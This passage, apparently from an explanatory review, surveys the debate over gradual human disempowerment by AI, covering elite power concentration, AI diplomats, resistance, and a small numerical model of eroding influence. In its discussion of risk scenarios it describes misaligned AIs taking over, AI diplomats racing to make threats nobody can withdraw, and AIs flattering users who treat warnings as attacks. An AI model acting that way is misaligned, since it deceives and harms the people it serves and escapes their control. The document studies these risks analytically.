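*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts many of these mechanisms but doubts that they would disempower everybody. If AIs do all the work and don't own property, the income goes to the people who own the capital, and they would still decide what to buy, including which culture to pay for. More likely, a small elite would end up with nearly all the power. That would be terrible for most people, but other people would be the cause, and humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

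The author then asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if their AIs were truthful and served them. The AIs would warn them, and a group that small could probably reach an agreement. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AIs is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

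*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by an author of the original paper, replies that even AIs fully aligned with the people they represent might fail to solve collective problems. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might find a settlement or might race to make threats that nobody could withdraw. The author is unsure which would happen, and says it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter. There is little evidence either way about agents that capable, though simple instructions fixed much of the poor coordination among the agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested.

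*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether moderate misalignment could last. Millions of AIs would be working on alignment research for years while humans gradually lost power. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, they would help align their successors even better. If they weren't, the result would be closer to an ordinary takeover by misaligned AIs. Gradual disempowerment therefore needs either AIs that stay between these extremes or a society that could fix them and chooses not to. The post suggests the second could happen if people came to prefer flattering AIs and saw warnings as attacks on their status.

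People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows them down, such as protest, organised resistance and changes of mind. He expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly well before the technology is powerful enough to displace everyone. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest but expect automated surveillance and policing to make it less effective.

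The disagreement is partly about whether people's ability to resist shrinks along with their influence. Suppose human influence starts at 100% and AI erodes 2% of what remains each year. If resistance wins back 5% of the lost influence each year, however little people have left, influence settles at about 71%. If resistance weakens in proportion to people's remaining influence, influence settles at 60%. But if the erosion speeds up to 6% a year, influence settles at about 45% in the first case and falls toward zero in the second.
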